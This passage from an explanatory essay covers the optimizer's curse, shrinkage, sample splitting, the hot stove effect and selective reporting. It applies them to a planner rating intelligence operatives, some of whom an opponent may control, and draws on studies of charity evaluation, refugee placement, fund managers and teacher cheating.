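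One commenter replied that a prior which is hard to defend is also hard to attack, and that if nobody knows whether a correction will go too far or not far enough, this is no argument against making one. The commenter also asked how anyone would adjust for the curse without using probabilities at least implicitly. Christian Smith suggested favouring options that look good under several different models and distrusting those that look good under only one. But another commenter noted that this invites a similar curse, because a planner who picks the option favoured by the most models will tend to pick one whose count is inflated by luck.

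The first commenter and Christian Smith disagreed most sharply over whether a planner knows how uncertain its estimates are. The first commenter held that the curse changes the ranking only when someone compares well-understood options with poorly understood ones, and that calling a belief more or less robust already captures the difference. Smith answered that poorly understood options are not all equally uncertain, and that a planner is partly ignorant of how uncertain each one is. If he is right, the planner may choose the wrong option as well as make inaccurate forecasts. An error in a that is the same for every option doesn't change the ranking, but errors that differ between options can put the wrong one first, even when the original ranking was right.

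GiveWell has acknowledged the curse but has not applied a formal correction, partly because the quantities that the formula needs are hard to find and partly because it believes that its scrutiny of promising charities already reduces the problem. A second look at the leading options does tend to uncover errors in their favor, and a planner that then applied the full correction would discount for those errors twice. GiveWell also makes some adjustments for weak evidence. It multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence that treated children earn more as adults comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. With a prior average of zero, this is equivalent to assuming that the standard deviation of the errors is about 2.6 times that of the true effects.

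However, scrutinising each option separately doesn't remove the bias that arises when someone compares them. If two programmes receive equally careful review but one remains much more uncertain, taking both estimates at face value favours the uncertain one. GiveWell partly avoids this by limiting one of its funds to programmes backed by many randomised trials. This works like the rule of choosing only among well-evidenced options, which did well in the simulation, but it excludes any speculative option that would have been worth the risk.

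### Choosing with one half of the evidence and estimating with the other

Sample splitting needs no prior. The planner divides its evidence at random into two halves, chooses an option using the first, and estimates that option's value using only the second. Luck in the first half may have decided the choice, but it doesn't affect the estimate if the errors in the two halves are independent. If those errors also average to zero, so does the error in the final estimate.

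Choosing with only half the evidence makes the planner more likely to pick the worse option. Suppose the true values of two options differ by one standard error of their estimated difference, as measured with all the evidence. With all the evidence, the planner picks the worse option about 16 percent of the time. With half the evidence, the standard error is 1.41 times as large, and the planner picks the worse option about 24 percent of the time. The planner's forecast is also less precise, because it too uses only half the data.

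Cross-fitting recovers some of what is lost by splitting the evidence. The planner uses one half to choose an option and the other to estimate its value, then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two estimates. This uses all the evidence for both choosing and estimating, but no piece for both in the same run. If the two halves favour different options, however, the average is not an estimate of either option's value.

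Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two options and between 20 and 100 participants, running each setting 20,000 times. They also tested the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the planner's own data and repeats the choice in each. It then subtracts the average amount by which the winner's estimate overshoots in these samples. The table gives their recommendations by the size of the true difference between the options, in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

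| What the planner wants | No difference | Difference of 0.2 to 0.5 | Difference of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unbiased forecast for the chosen option | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| An unbiased estimate of the best option's value | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| The best choice | Any method | No correction | No correction |

No method was best for every purpose. When Berman and colleagues based the simulation on real experiments from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, cross-fitting still had the least bias in forecasting the chosen option, shrinkage had the smallest average squared error, and uncorrected estimates still led to the best choices. A planner also needs to know how much its options differ to find its column in the table, which is close to the problem it had with the prior.

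Removing the bias can make a decision harder. A planner deciding whether to replace a working arrangement needs to know whether the alternative is better. Corrections such as the bootstrap tend to make an estimate more variable, and Berman and colleagues note that the planner may end up with an unbiased estimate that is too imprecise to help decide whether to switch.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, tried to avoid losing data to a split by calculating the bias directly and subtracting it. They tested this on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The uncorrected estimate overstated the portfolio's performance. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses on four-fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, understated it because each choice used less data than the real one. Their formula came close to the true value, but it requires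 a mathematical description of the objective and of how the data determine the choice. An investor may have such a description, but a planner choosing between people usually doesn't.

All of these methods correct errors that differ from one piece of evidence to the next. If a handler gives an operative too much credit in every report, both halves of the record contain the same exaggeration, and splitting the record does not remove it.

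### When the model itself is wrong

The same problem affects planners that rely on statistical models. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin examined what they call model-based evaluation. An organisation fits a model to past decisions, uses it to find a better way of deciding, and then estimates how much better the new way would be. The outcomes of decisions that nobody took are unknown, so the analyst fills them in with a model's predictions.

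They searched a leading journal, *Management Science*, for papers from 2015 to 2024 that did this. A language model screened 875 titles and abstracts and picked out 111, which the three researchers checked by hand. That left 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the gain. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of the 53 evaluated the new policy with the same model used to choose it. Twenty-five defended the result by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by showing that it was stable when they varied the data. Only nine gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimisation. The search looked for papers that claimed a gain in the abstract, so these proportions describe such papers, not the whole field.

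Several of the papers used separate data for part of the process. Bastani and colleagues show with two constructed examples why even a full split may not help. The first is the case mentioned earlier, in which an accurate model gives its highest rating to a treatment with no benefit. Suppose the benefit rises steadily with the dose, peaks at 100 when the dose is 99 percent of the maximum, and then drops to zero. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data, is typically off by only about 6, but it recommends the maximum dose and predicts a benefit of 99.5. If the analyst splits the data and fits a second line to the other half, the result is the same line with the same error, because the error was not due to chance.

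The second example uses a model that can represent the truth. Refugees go to one of two cities, and their chances of finding work depend on a personal trait, not on the city. Nearly all of them went to city B, so the data can't show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. Analysts usually add a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small to avoid fitting noise, and here the penalty splits the trait's effect equally between the two explanations. The model then predicts that people with a high value of the trait will do better in B and the others in A. The estimated gain from assigning people to cities this way isn't real. With enough data, a model fitted to a separate sample makes almost the same mistake.

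The penalty in this example, known as ridge regression, is a form of shrinkage equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero for every coefficient. It makes the model more accurate for people like those in the data, but also makes it predict a false benefit from sending people to different places. So shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse when the prior is right, but a wrong prior can produce systematic errors for an optimiser to find.

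### The dispute over refugee placement

Bastani and colleagues then built a simulation modeled on refugee resettlement. Resettlement agencies in the United States decide which city each arriving refugee goes to, and researchers have proposed algorithms that would match people to places where they are more likely to find work. Published evaluations have reported employment gains of 22 to 75 percent.

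In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a city score, and no city suited one person more than another. If two refugees have personal scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and two cities have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, sending the first refugee to the better city gives chances of 0.5 and 0.2. Swapping them gives 0.3 and 0.4. The total is 0.7 either way. As long as every city fills its places, no assignment can raise expected employment.

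The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 new ones among 43 locations, and repeated the assignment 250 times. With the type of model used in the best-known study, by Bansak and others in 2018, model-based evaluation showed gains of around 60 percent when the true gain was zero. The models had passed the usual checks of accuracy and calibration. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, though the researchers caution that this pattern reversed under other simulation settings. Re-evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data, as a second study of refugee placement had done, reduced the false gain for some types of model but not for others. The results show that model-based evaluation can show a large benefit when there is none, but the researchers stress that they do not prove the real algorithms useless.

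An analyst can evaluate the algorithm without a model if chance played a part in the original placements. The method, called inverse probability weighting, uses only the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. The estimate is based on real outcomes, so the model's errors can't inflate it, but the method discards most of the data. If 43 locations took equal numbers, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone to the recommended location by chance.

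Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism privately to the teams behind both studies before publishing it, and Bansak and colleagues responded with estimates of this kind. They used real placements from a large resettlement agency, whose staff had assigned refugees without ties in the country in a way unrelated to their expected employment. About 33.7 percent of those in the original study's data had found work. The algorithm would have raised that share by 13.2 percentage points according to the original method and by 14.2 points according to inverse probability weighting, which had a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8.

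Bansak and colleagues repeated the comparison in ten variants, changing the data, the type of model and the treatment of small locations. The model-free estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points and were higher than the model-based ones in six of the ten. A mixed method, which starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with real outcomes where possible, gave broadly similar results. They concluded that the winner's curse had not produced the original gains. They suggest that their models had pulled predictions towards the middle, and that the resulting underestimate offset any overestimate from selection.

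This is good evidence that the algorithm would have helped, but weaker evidence about the size of the curse. Four of the ten model-free intervals include zero, and the variants draw on overlapping data, so they are not ten separate confirmations. A true gain of half the original figure would also fall well within the first interval. Bastani and colleagues had predicted that, with a moderate amount of data, a model can look precise and convincing while the unbiased check is too noisy to show that it is wrong.

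Even that noisy check depended on the placements being partly random. An intelligence service normally gives a task to the person it thinks most suitable, so its records contain few cases in which someone else got the same task by chance. It can fit a model to those records, or choose a prior and shrink its estimates, but it has much less evidence than the resettlement agency for checking whether the model or the prior was wrong. Checking is even harder if the prior leaves out the possibility that someone is deceiving the service.

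## What happens when operatives are rated, promoted and dropped

So far, the planner has made a single choice from estimates it already had. But an intelligence service usually works with the same people for years, and each round of reports affects who gets the next task. We assume for now that all the operatives are honest and that the planner eventually learns whether each report it receives was right.

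### Twenty operatives with ten reports each

Suppose twenty operatives are each right half the time, and the planner has checked ten reports from each. Each operative has a 5.5 percent chance of getting eight or more right, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 68 percent. On average, the best of the twenty records is 7.9 out of 10, yet the operative who earned it will still be right half the time on future reports.

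Real operatives differ in reliability. Suppose their reliability still averages 50 percent, but with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so that about two-thirds of them are right between 35 and 65 percent of the time. (The figures below assume a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5.) The best record now averages 8.8 out of 10, because the operative who holds it usually has both skill and luck, and that operative's true reliability averages 69 percent. With ten reports each, luck and real differences contribute equally to the variation in the records, so the weight in the shrinkage formula is 0.5 and half of any lead over the average is real.

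With forty reports each, four-fifths of a lead would be real. If reliability varied by only 5 points instead of 15, about a tenth of a lead based on ten reports would be real.

The planner can tell roughly which case applies from the spread of the records. The number of correct reports has a standard deviation of about 1.6 if the operatives are all equal and about 2.1 in the mixed group.

### After the promotion

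The planner now gives more work to the operative with the best record. In the coin-toss case, about half of the new reports are right, so the operative's overall record falls from 79 percent to 64 percent by the twentieth report and 56 percent by the fiftieth. The planner might conclude that the operative has become careless or lost access, although nothing about the operative has changed.

The second-best of the original records averages 7.2 out of 10. Once the favourite has fallen to 64 percent, the runner-up often looks better, and the planner may switch. It could go through several favourites this way, each seeming to get worse soon after being promoted.

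Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, uses regression to the mean to explain the complaint that organisations promote people into jobs they can't do. In his model, a worker's performance is the sum of lasting ability and a temporary component, such as luck or measurement error. His example is a firm that promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. One in eight will succeed, but seven in eight of those will fail to do it again.

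In the mixed group, a planner can make a good forecast by shrinking a record of 88 percent to 69 percent, but this doesn't prevent the record from falling. The planner can, however, change the standard for promotion. In one of Lazear's examples, ability and luck vary equally, and a difficult job suits only workers whose ability is at least two standard deviations above average. The firm should require measured performance about four standard deviations of ability above average. About one worker in 44 is suited to the job but only one in 430 meets the standard, so the firm turns away more than nine out of ten suitable people. A lower standard would admit more suitable workers, but even more additional unsuitable ones. Lazear also finds that firms should observe workers for longer before promoting them when luck matters more.

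*The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* examines how 3,400 pension funds and other institutions hired and fired outside investment managers between 1994 and 2003. The institutions tended to hire managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, but these managers didn't go on beating it. When an institution replaced a manager, it would have earned about the same by keeping the old one. This is what one would expect if most of the difference in past returns was luck.

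A later working paper, *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2020), studied the placement of $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017 and found that the chosen firms went on to earn significantly less than the ones passed over. Regression to the mean can't explain this by itself, because it would bring the chosen firms back towards the level of the others, not below it. Personal connections also influenced the choices, and connected firms did no better than the rest and often worse. So the institutions were probably making other mistakes besides trusting lucky records.

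### The hot stove effect

Researchers can see how investment managers perform after a client fires them, because the managers go on producing returns. But a planner that drops an operative usually gets no more reports from that person, so it can't learn whether the operative was merely unlucky.

People and organisations repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they keep testing the options they overrate and stop testing the ones they underrate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from a cat that jumped on a hot stove and will never jump on one again, even a cold one, as Fujikawa retells it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. Denrell and March argue that the effect makes people and organisations avoid risky and unfamiliar options even if they have no dislike of risk or change.

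Suppose the planner with twenty coin-toss operatives drops everyone with four or fewer correct reports out of ten. On average it drops seven or eight people, whose records average 34 percent and stay there because they file no more reports. The records of those it keeps average 60 percent at first, then 55 percent after ten more reports each. This leaves a gap of 21 points between the two groups, even though all twenty operatives are equally reliable. Anyone reviewing the files would probably think the planner had chosen well.

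In the mixed group, someone with four correct reports is probably below average, but still has about a one in three chance of being above average.

Using people less after a bad start is enough to produce the effect, even if the planner never drops anyone completely, as Denrell (2020) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In his example, a learner makes two observations of something whose true average is 0. If their average is positive, the learner makes ten more observations; otherwise it makes one more. After a first average of +1, the expected final average over all twelve observations is 2/12, or about 0.17. After a first average of −1, the expected final average over all three is −2/3, or about −0.67. If the observations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is too low 59 percent of the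 time.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems also give up a good option after one unlucky result. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, asked 11 AI models to choose between two software tools for a routine task. Each model had a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, which showed that one was clearly more reliable. It also had a short lesson that the same model had written in an earlier session, after reading about a single run whose outcome Nakayashiki had assigned. When the lesson was about a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when they had an irrelevant note instead. A lucky success by the worse tool did not detectably make them choose it more often.

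The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39 percent of the time after reading its lesson about the failure, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Most of the effect also came from tasks with no statement in the log that failures were independent, so a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had just developed a fault. The study is a single-author preprint that used invented tasks. It ended after one choice, so it doesn't show whether the models would eventually have gone back to the better tool. It also doesn't show that they would treat a person the same way.

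### Why most records are too low and the favourite's is too high

The hot stove effect can make a set of records too low on average even when the optimizer's curse makes the record chosen from that set too high.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved the downward bias for a wide range of methods. They assume that a better record never makes the planner less likely to use an option, and that when the planner passes over an option, that option's record doesn't affect which of the others the planner uses. If both conditions hold and the planner stops after a fixed number of rounds, each option's record is, on average, at or below its true value. It equals the true value on average only if the option's results don't affect how often the planner uses it.

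The paper's simplest example has two options and three rounds. Suppose two operatives, each right half the time, send one report each. The one with the better record gets the third task, or the first operative does if they are tied. The first two reports can turn out in four equally likely ways. For each of these, the table averages the operatives' records over the two possible results of the third report, right or wrong.

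| First reports | Who gets the third task | First operative's record | Second operative's record | Higher of the two records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | First | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the first operative's right | First | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Only the second operative's right | Second | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Both wrong | First | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Average | | 44% | 44% | 69% |

Each operative's record averages 44 percent, 6 points too low, but the higher of the two records averages 69 percent, 19 points too high. Both can be true because the higher record sometimes belongs to one operative and sometimes to the other, depending on who was lucky. Nie and colleagues explain the difference between their result and the winner's curse in the same way. The record is probably too low for an operative the planner named before seeing any reports, but probably too high for whoever is currently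 at the top.

The downward bias can be substantial when there is little evidence. In simulations with five options and twenty observations in total, Nie and colleagues found that the records were too low by about a third of the standard deviation of a single observation, under each of three common methods for choosing the next option.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, objected that the earlier paper's title could mislead people who use such data into assuming that the record of the best option was also an underestimate, and therefore safe to rely on. They separated three decisions that depend on the evidence: which option to test next, when to stop testing, and which option to report on. Testing more of what looks good lowers the average record. Stopping because a record looks good raises it, and so does choosing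 an option because its record looks good.

Stopping a trial early can greatly inflate the record of even a single operative. Suppose a planner tries out a new person and ends the trial at the first correct report. If the person is right 30 percent of the time, the final record averages 52 percent. It is inflated because the trial always ends on a correct report, sometimes the very first, which leaves a perfect record.

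When a planner bases all three decisions on the evidence, the overall direction of the bias isn't obvious. Shin and colleagues worked it out for a well-known method called lil'UCB, which favours options that have either a high average or little evidence. It stops when one option has received a large enough share of the observations, and reports that option as the best. They proved that the reported option's record is too high on average, however many options there are. In their simulations, the overestimate was larger when the options were further apart, because lil'UCB makes an easy decision sooner and so has fewer observations when it stops. With a fixed amount of evidence, the overestimate is smaller when the options are further apart.

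Denrell showed that if a planner starts with the right prior and makes a Bayesian update on every report, its estimates are correct on average across all operatives, even when it gives more tasks to those who start well. But when the true values and errors are normally distributed, more than half of the estimates still end up below the prior mean. Operatives who start badly tend to keep slightly low estimates, and a smaller number of higher estimates balance these out. Denrell suggests that this kind of sampling could help explain why people tend to underestimate how trustworthy others are.

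### Selection in layers

Until now, the planner has seen every report. Suppose instead that each of the twenty operatives writes five reports and sends only the one that looks best. An operative may do this honestly, because the courier has room for only one report and the operative wants it to be useful.

Suppose twenty operatives have equally good access, and each writes five reports but sends only the most favorable. Each report measures access with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. If each operative had written only one report, the highest of the twenty would overstate access by 1.9 on average. With five reports each, the highest of the twenty that arrive is also the highest of the hundred written, so it overstates access by 2.5 on average. A planner that corrected only for choosing among twenty would still overestimate access by about 0.6.

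More layers make the difference larger. If ten regional offices each have twenty such operatives and forward only the best report they receive, the planner sees ten reports selected from a thousand. Judging by those ten, the planner would expect an overestimate of about 1.5, but the actual one is about 3.2. This happens even though everyone simply passes on the report that seems most valuable, without altering it.

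Shrinkage can also correct too little, because it assumes that errors average zero, whereas the error in the best of five reports averages 1.16. Suppose the operatives' true access averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so that the formula halves each estimate. A typical operative, whose true value is 0, has a best report of 1.16, which the formula reduces to 0.58. The highest of the twenty reports averages about 3.4, which the formula reduces to 1.7, while the true value averages about 1.5. The remaining error is smaller for the highest report because the best of five errors varies less than a single error, so a very high report is somewhat better evidence of good access than the formula assumes.

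The problem gets worse if the planner also uses these reports to calculate its prior average. That average will then be 1.16 too high, and the planner will shrink every estimate towards it. A group of average operatives who send only their best reports can look as if they have unusually good access.

The ranking is also less accurate if some operatives are more selective than others about which reports they send. Someone who sends every report will look worse than an equally good colleague who sends one in five. If the planner judges each of them on one report and doesn't know about the selection, the gap averages 1.16 before shrinkage and 0.58 after it.

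Selecting reports before sending them does less harm when each report is about a separate matter. If the planner has the right prior for such reports and uses the same estimates that the operative used to choose among them, the four unsent reports don't affect what the planner should conclude from the fifth. This is the Bayesian argument that Dawid discussed. Selection causes trouble when the planner treats the best of several reports on the same question as if it were the only one.

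### What keeps the bias small

Frequent outcomes reduce the errors and expose an overrated favourite sooner. In the mixed group described earlier, half of an operative's lead is real after ten checked reports each, and nine-tenths after ninety. But outcomes from the operatives still at work don't correct the records of those the planner has dropped.

Those records improve only if the planner sometimes uses people who don't currently look best. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a method that always used the current leader still had an average bias of about −0.2 standard deviations after 1,000 rounds. A method that made one choice in ten at random had almost no bias in the long run, but random choices give some tasks to people who really are worse. Denrell and March found the same trade-off in organisations. An organisation that adapts more slowly or less precisely is less likely to reject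 a good option too soon, but more likely to stay with a bad one.

Independent checks help because the planner can keep them separate from the evidence it uses to choose. Nie and colleagues tried a version of sample splitting. They took two observations each time and left out the second when choosing what to test next. This removed the bias, but in short simulations the average squared error rose by 1 to 35 percent. If operatives send only their best reports, regular checks would also show how inflated those reports usually are. The planner could then mark down future reports without knowing how many the operatives had held back, as long as they kept selecting reports in the same way.

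Records of what the operatives did not send would help even more. If all twenty sent all five reports and the planner averaged each person's five, the expected overestimate for equally good operatives would fall from 2.5 to about 0.8. If they disclosed only how many reports they had written, the planner could at least correct for a choice among a hundred reports. That correction would still depend on an accurate count, which the planner can reasonably expect only while the operatives are honest.

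## When operatives control the evidence about their own work

So far every operative has been honest, and the errors in their records came from luck or from an innocent choice of what to send. If an opponent controls some of them and knows roughly what the planner rewards, the opponent can supply reports to match. The errors in those operatives' records then no longer average to zero, and they don't shrink as reports accumulate.

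### A pool with a few controlled operatives

In an illustrative case, an opponent controls 50 of 1,000 operatives, or 5 percent. Only 2 percent of the honest operatives have an outstanding record, because few people are both well placed and lucky. Half of the controlled operatives have one, because the opponent can give them whatever makes a record look good. That makes 19 honest operatives and 25 controlled ones with outstanding records, so the opponent controls about 57 percent of this group. It controls 2.6 percent of the other 956 operatives.

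A planner that compares more people is more likely to find an outstanding record, and so more likely to pick someone the opponent controls. If the planner picks someone at random from this pool, the chance that the opponent controls that person is 5 percent. If it picks the person with the best record out of 20, the chance is about 35 percent, and out of 100 it is about 56 percent.

The calculation is simplest in odds:

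odds of control = (controlled share / honest share) × (outstanding rate if controlled / outstanding rate if honest)

Here that is (5/95) × (50/2), or about 1.3 to 1. The table changes one number at a time, first by a factor of five in the reassuring direction, then by a factor of two in the worrying direction. Each cell shows the share of outstanding records that belong to controlled operatives.

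| Number changed | Five times more reassuring | Twice as worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operatives controlled (5%) | 1%: 20% | 10%: 74% |
| Controlled operatives with outstanding records (50%) | 10%: 21% | 100%: 72% |
| Honest operatives with outstanding records (2%) | 10%: 21% | 1%: 72% |

Equal proportional changes have almost equal effects, so the most important number is the one the planner is most likely to have badly wrong. The 50 percent can at most double, but the share of controlled operatives could be out by a factor of ten in either direction, because the planner can't count the ones it hasn't discovered. The planner can't work out that share from its own files either. In this pool 4.4 percent of all operatives have outstanding records, and the planner would see the same figure if everyone were honest and 4.4 percent did outstanding work.

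Something similar happens in schools. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results when the city retested 117 classrooms under tighter control in spring 2002. The classes Jacob and Levitt most suspected of cheating had gained almost twice the city average of 14.3 points in reading, but they lost 16.2 points on the retest, which left them with an ordinary year's progress. Classes with large gains that had aroused no suspicion had gained 20.6 points and kept the whole gain on the retest.

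If luck had produced the large gains, both groups should have slipped back somewhat. Shrinking every large gain by the same proportion would have left the cheats' results too high and the good teachers' too low. The mathematics results were less clear-cut. The suspected classes lost over 10 points and the good ones lost 3.3. Jacob and Levitt chose most of the classes for being extreme, so the retest can't show what fraction of all top-scoring classes had cheated.

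### Three planners

Suppose the planner rates each operative by the number of useful reports it expects from them in a year. Honest operatives' true values average 10, with a standard deviation of 4, and the errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of 3. Their ratings therefore have a standard deviation of 5, and the weight in the shrinkage formula is 0.64. Controlled operatives' ratings average 20, also with a standard deviation of 5, but their true value is 0 because the opponent releases only information it doesn't mind losing. As before, the opponent controls 5 percent of the pool. About 2 percent of honest operatives and half of the controlled ones have ratings of 20 or more, so this example is nearly the same as the earlier one, but with ratings on a continuous scale.

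One planner uses ratings as given. Another shrinks them to correct for honest noise only. A third also allows for deception by multiplying the shrunken rating by the probability that the operative is honest.

| Rating (face value) | Shrunk for noise | Chance of control | Shrunk, with deception in the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 15 | 13.2 | 5% | 12.5 |
| 17 | 14.5 | 10% | 13.0 |
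| 20 | 16.4 | 28% | 11.8 |
| 25 | 19.6 | 74% | 5.1 |
| 30 | 22.8 | 96% | 1.0 |

The planner that shrinks ratings to allow for noise still chooses the same operative as the planner that takes them at face value. If the opponent controls five of a hundred operatives, one of those five has the highest rating about 80 percent of the time. The face-value planner expects about 26 useful reports and the shrinking planner about 20, but both get fewer than 4 on average. The planner that allows for deception picks someone rated near 17 and gets about 13 useful reports, which is about what it expects.

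In this example, a higher rating always makes it more likely that an operative is controlled, but up to a rating of about 17, the prospect of better work outweighs the added risk. If two operatives are both rated above that, the planner should prefer the lower-rated one. The threshold depends on how much harm deception does. It would fall to about 15 if relying on a controlled operative did as much harm as 20 useful reports do good, instead of merely yielding nothing.

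Whether a high rating should lower trust also depends on which ratings the opponent aims for. Suppose the ratings of controlled operatives clustered around 17, with a standard deviation of only 2. An operative rated 17 would then have about a 26 percent chance of being controlled, one rated 25 would have less than half a percent, and those with the very best records would be the least likely to be controlled. So a high rating should lower trust only in the range where the ratio of controlled to honest operatives increases with the rating. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that even without an opponent, heavy-tailed errors can make the highest scores negatively correlated with true value.

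Allowing for deception leads to a worse choice when there is none. If all hundred operatives were honest, the top-rated one would supply about 18 useful reports on average, but a planner that still allowed for 5 percent control would choose one who supplied 14 or 15.

Even the third planner treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, let the people being rated respond to the way their ratings are used. In their model:

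observed record = natural record + m × β × gaming ability

Here β is how strongly the planner's decision depends on the record, and m is how easy the record is to manipulate. If all operatives were equally good at gaming the record, manipulation would raise every record by the same amount and the planner could subtract it. Because their gaming ability differs, a high record may reflect either good work or skill at gaming, and putting more weight on the record makes it a worse guide.

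Frankel and Kartik illustrate this with a planner that starts by ignoring gaming and using a weight of 1. If it keeps re-estimating the weight as behaviour changes, it might settle at 0.7. The best weight is lower, say 0.6, because people then manipulate less. But at 0.6 the data would seem to justify a weight of about 0.75, so the planner has to commit in advance to using the record less than it will later want to. Their result concerns gaming in general, and a hostile service may care about much more than the rating.

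### Why further reports stop correcting the rating

Honest operatives' records stabilize because each new report is a fair sample of their work. When an opponent controls an operative, the opponent chooses which reports the planner receives. It can send true reports about things it doesn't mind revealing, and every check the planner makes will confirm them. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists "input spoofing and filtering" among the ways systems with several actors fail. Here, filtering alone is enough to mislead the planner, even if every report is true.

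Suppose a planner thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the opponent controls an operative. Honest operatives are right 70 percent of the time, and the opponent, who knows the facts, makes its own operatives right 95 percent of the time on anything the planner can check. Ten correct reports in a row are 21 times as likely from a controlled operative as from an honest one, so they raise the chance of control to 53 percent. Nine correct reports and one wrong one would raise it to only 12 percent. But the opponent can add mistakes so that its operatives are also right 70 percent of the time, and then the planner's estimate will still be 5 percent after a thousand reports. By that point the planner has measured their accuracy on harmless matters very precisely, and may mistake this for knowledge of how they will behave when the stakes are high.

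In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), someone with uncertain motives becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe early trust-building followed by exploitation as the typical pattern in such models. If an operative gives the planner fifty true reports worth 1 each, then one deception that loses the planner 200, the operative's record is 98 percent accurate but the planner has a net loss of 150.

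The timing of deception makes it harder to learn from. Using a means of deception risks exposing it, so Axelrod (1979) modelled the choice between using it now and saving it for something more important. He inferred that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. A long run of accurate reports on small matters would encourage this overconfidence.

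A pool of operatives can still be useful when the opponent controls some of them. Suppose the planner asks a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely, honest operatives are right 70 percent of the time, and controlled ones always give the wrong answer. If the opponent controls 5 percent of the pool, a random operative is still right about 66 percent of the time. The answers become worthless only when the opponent controls about 29 percent. Crooked Timber's blog post *Gentlemen don't read other gentlemen's mail, yet again* argues that if counterspies can produce misleading information most of the time, spies are useless even when their reports are correct. That claim is too strong for the whole pool in this example.

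Among operatives with outstanding records, though, the opponent controls 57 percent. If the operatives it controls always lied, the planner would do better to believe the opposite of what it heard. A careful opponent would therefore have them tell the truth about a third of the time, so that the planner could do no better than a coin toss. The claim therefore fails for the whole pool but can hold for the sources the planner trusts most.

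### When several sources agree

Planners often look for a second source. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning about evidence, gives a toy model of how much a second report can help. A witness reports the colour of a ball drawn from one of two boxes. If he never lied, a report of "white" would multiply the odds of one box by about 13. If he rolls a die each time and lies on a six, the multiplier falls to about 4. Two such reports about separate draws, with a separate roll for each, together shift the odds about as much as one report from a witness who never lies. But if two witnesses described the same draw and a single roll decided whether both lied, the second report would add nothing.

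Further agreement can even reduce confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed this for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. In 1 percent of line-ups, some flaw leads each witness to pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. Starting from an even chance of guilt, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94 percent. With ten, their formula gives only about 59 percent, because ten witnesses at a fair line-up would hardly ever all agree, so the line-up was probably flawed.

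A flawed line-up is merely uninformative, so in their model confidence falls back towards 50 percent. An opponent who directs all the sources makes them agree on something false, and confidence can fall much further. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one opponent controls every source and has them all assert the same falsehood. Otherwise they are honest and independent, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If the claim was as likely as not beforehand, its probability is:

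| Sources that all agree | If surely independent | With a 5% chance of common control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 67% |
| 3 | 93% | 81% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 35% |

The figures depend heavily on how often honest sources disagree. If each source were right 95 percent of the time, agreement among all ten would be unremarkable, and the claim would still be about 92 percent likely. Unanimous agreement is suspicious when the question is hard. The optimizer's curse can make this worse, because a planner that selects the best-corroborated story from many will tend to pick one that a single opponent has arranged.

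### Goodhart's law and adverse selection

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it to pursue that goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, two of which correspond to the problems here. The regressional form, in which selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, is the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule, and the planner does this when it shrinks its estimates to account for unintentional noise.

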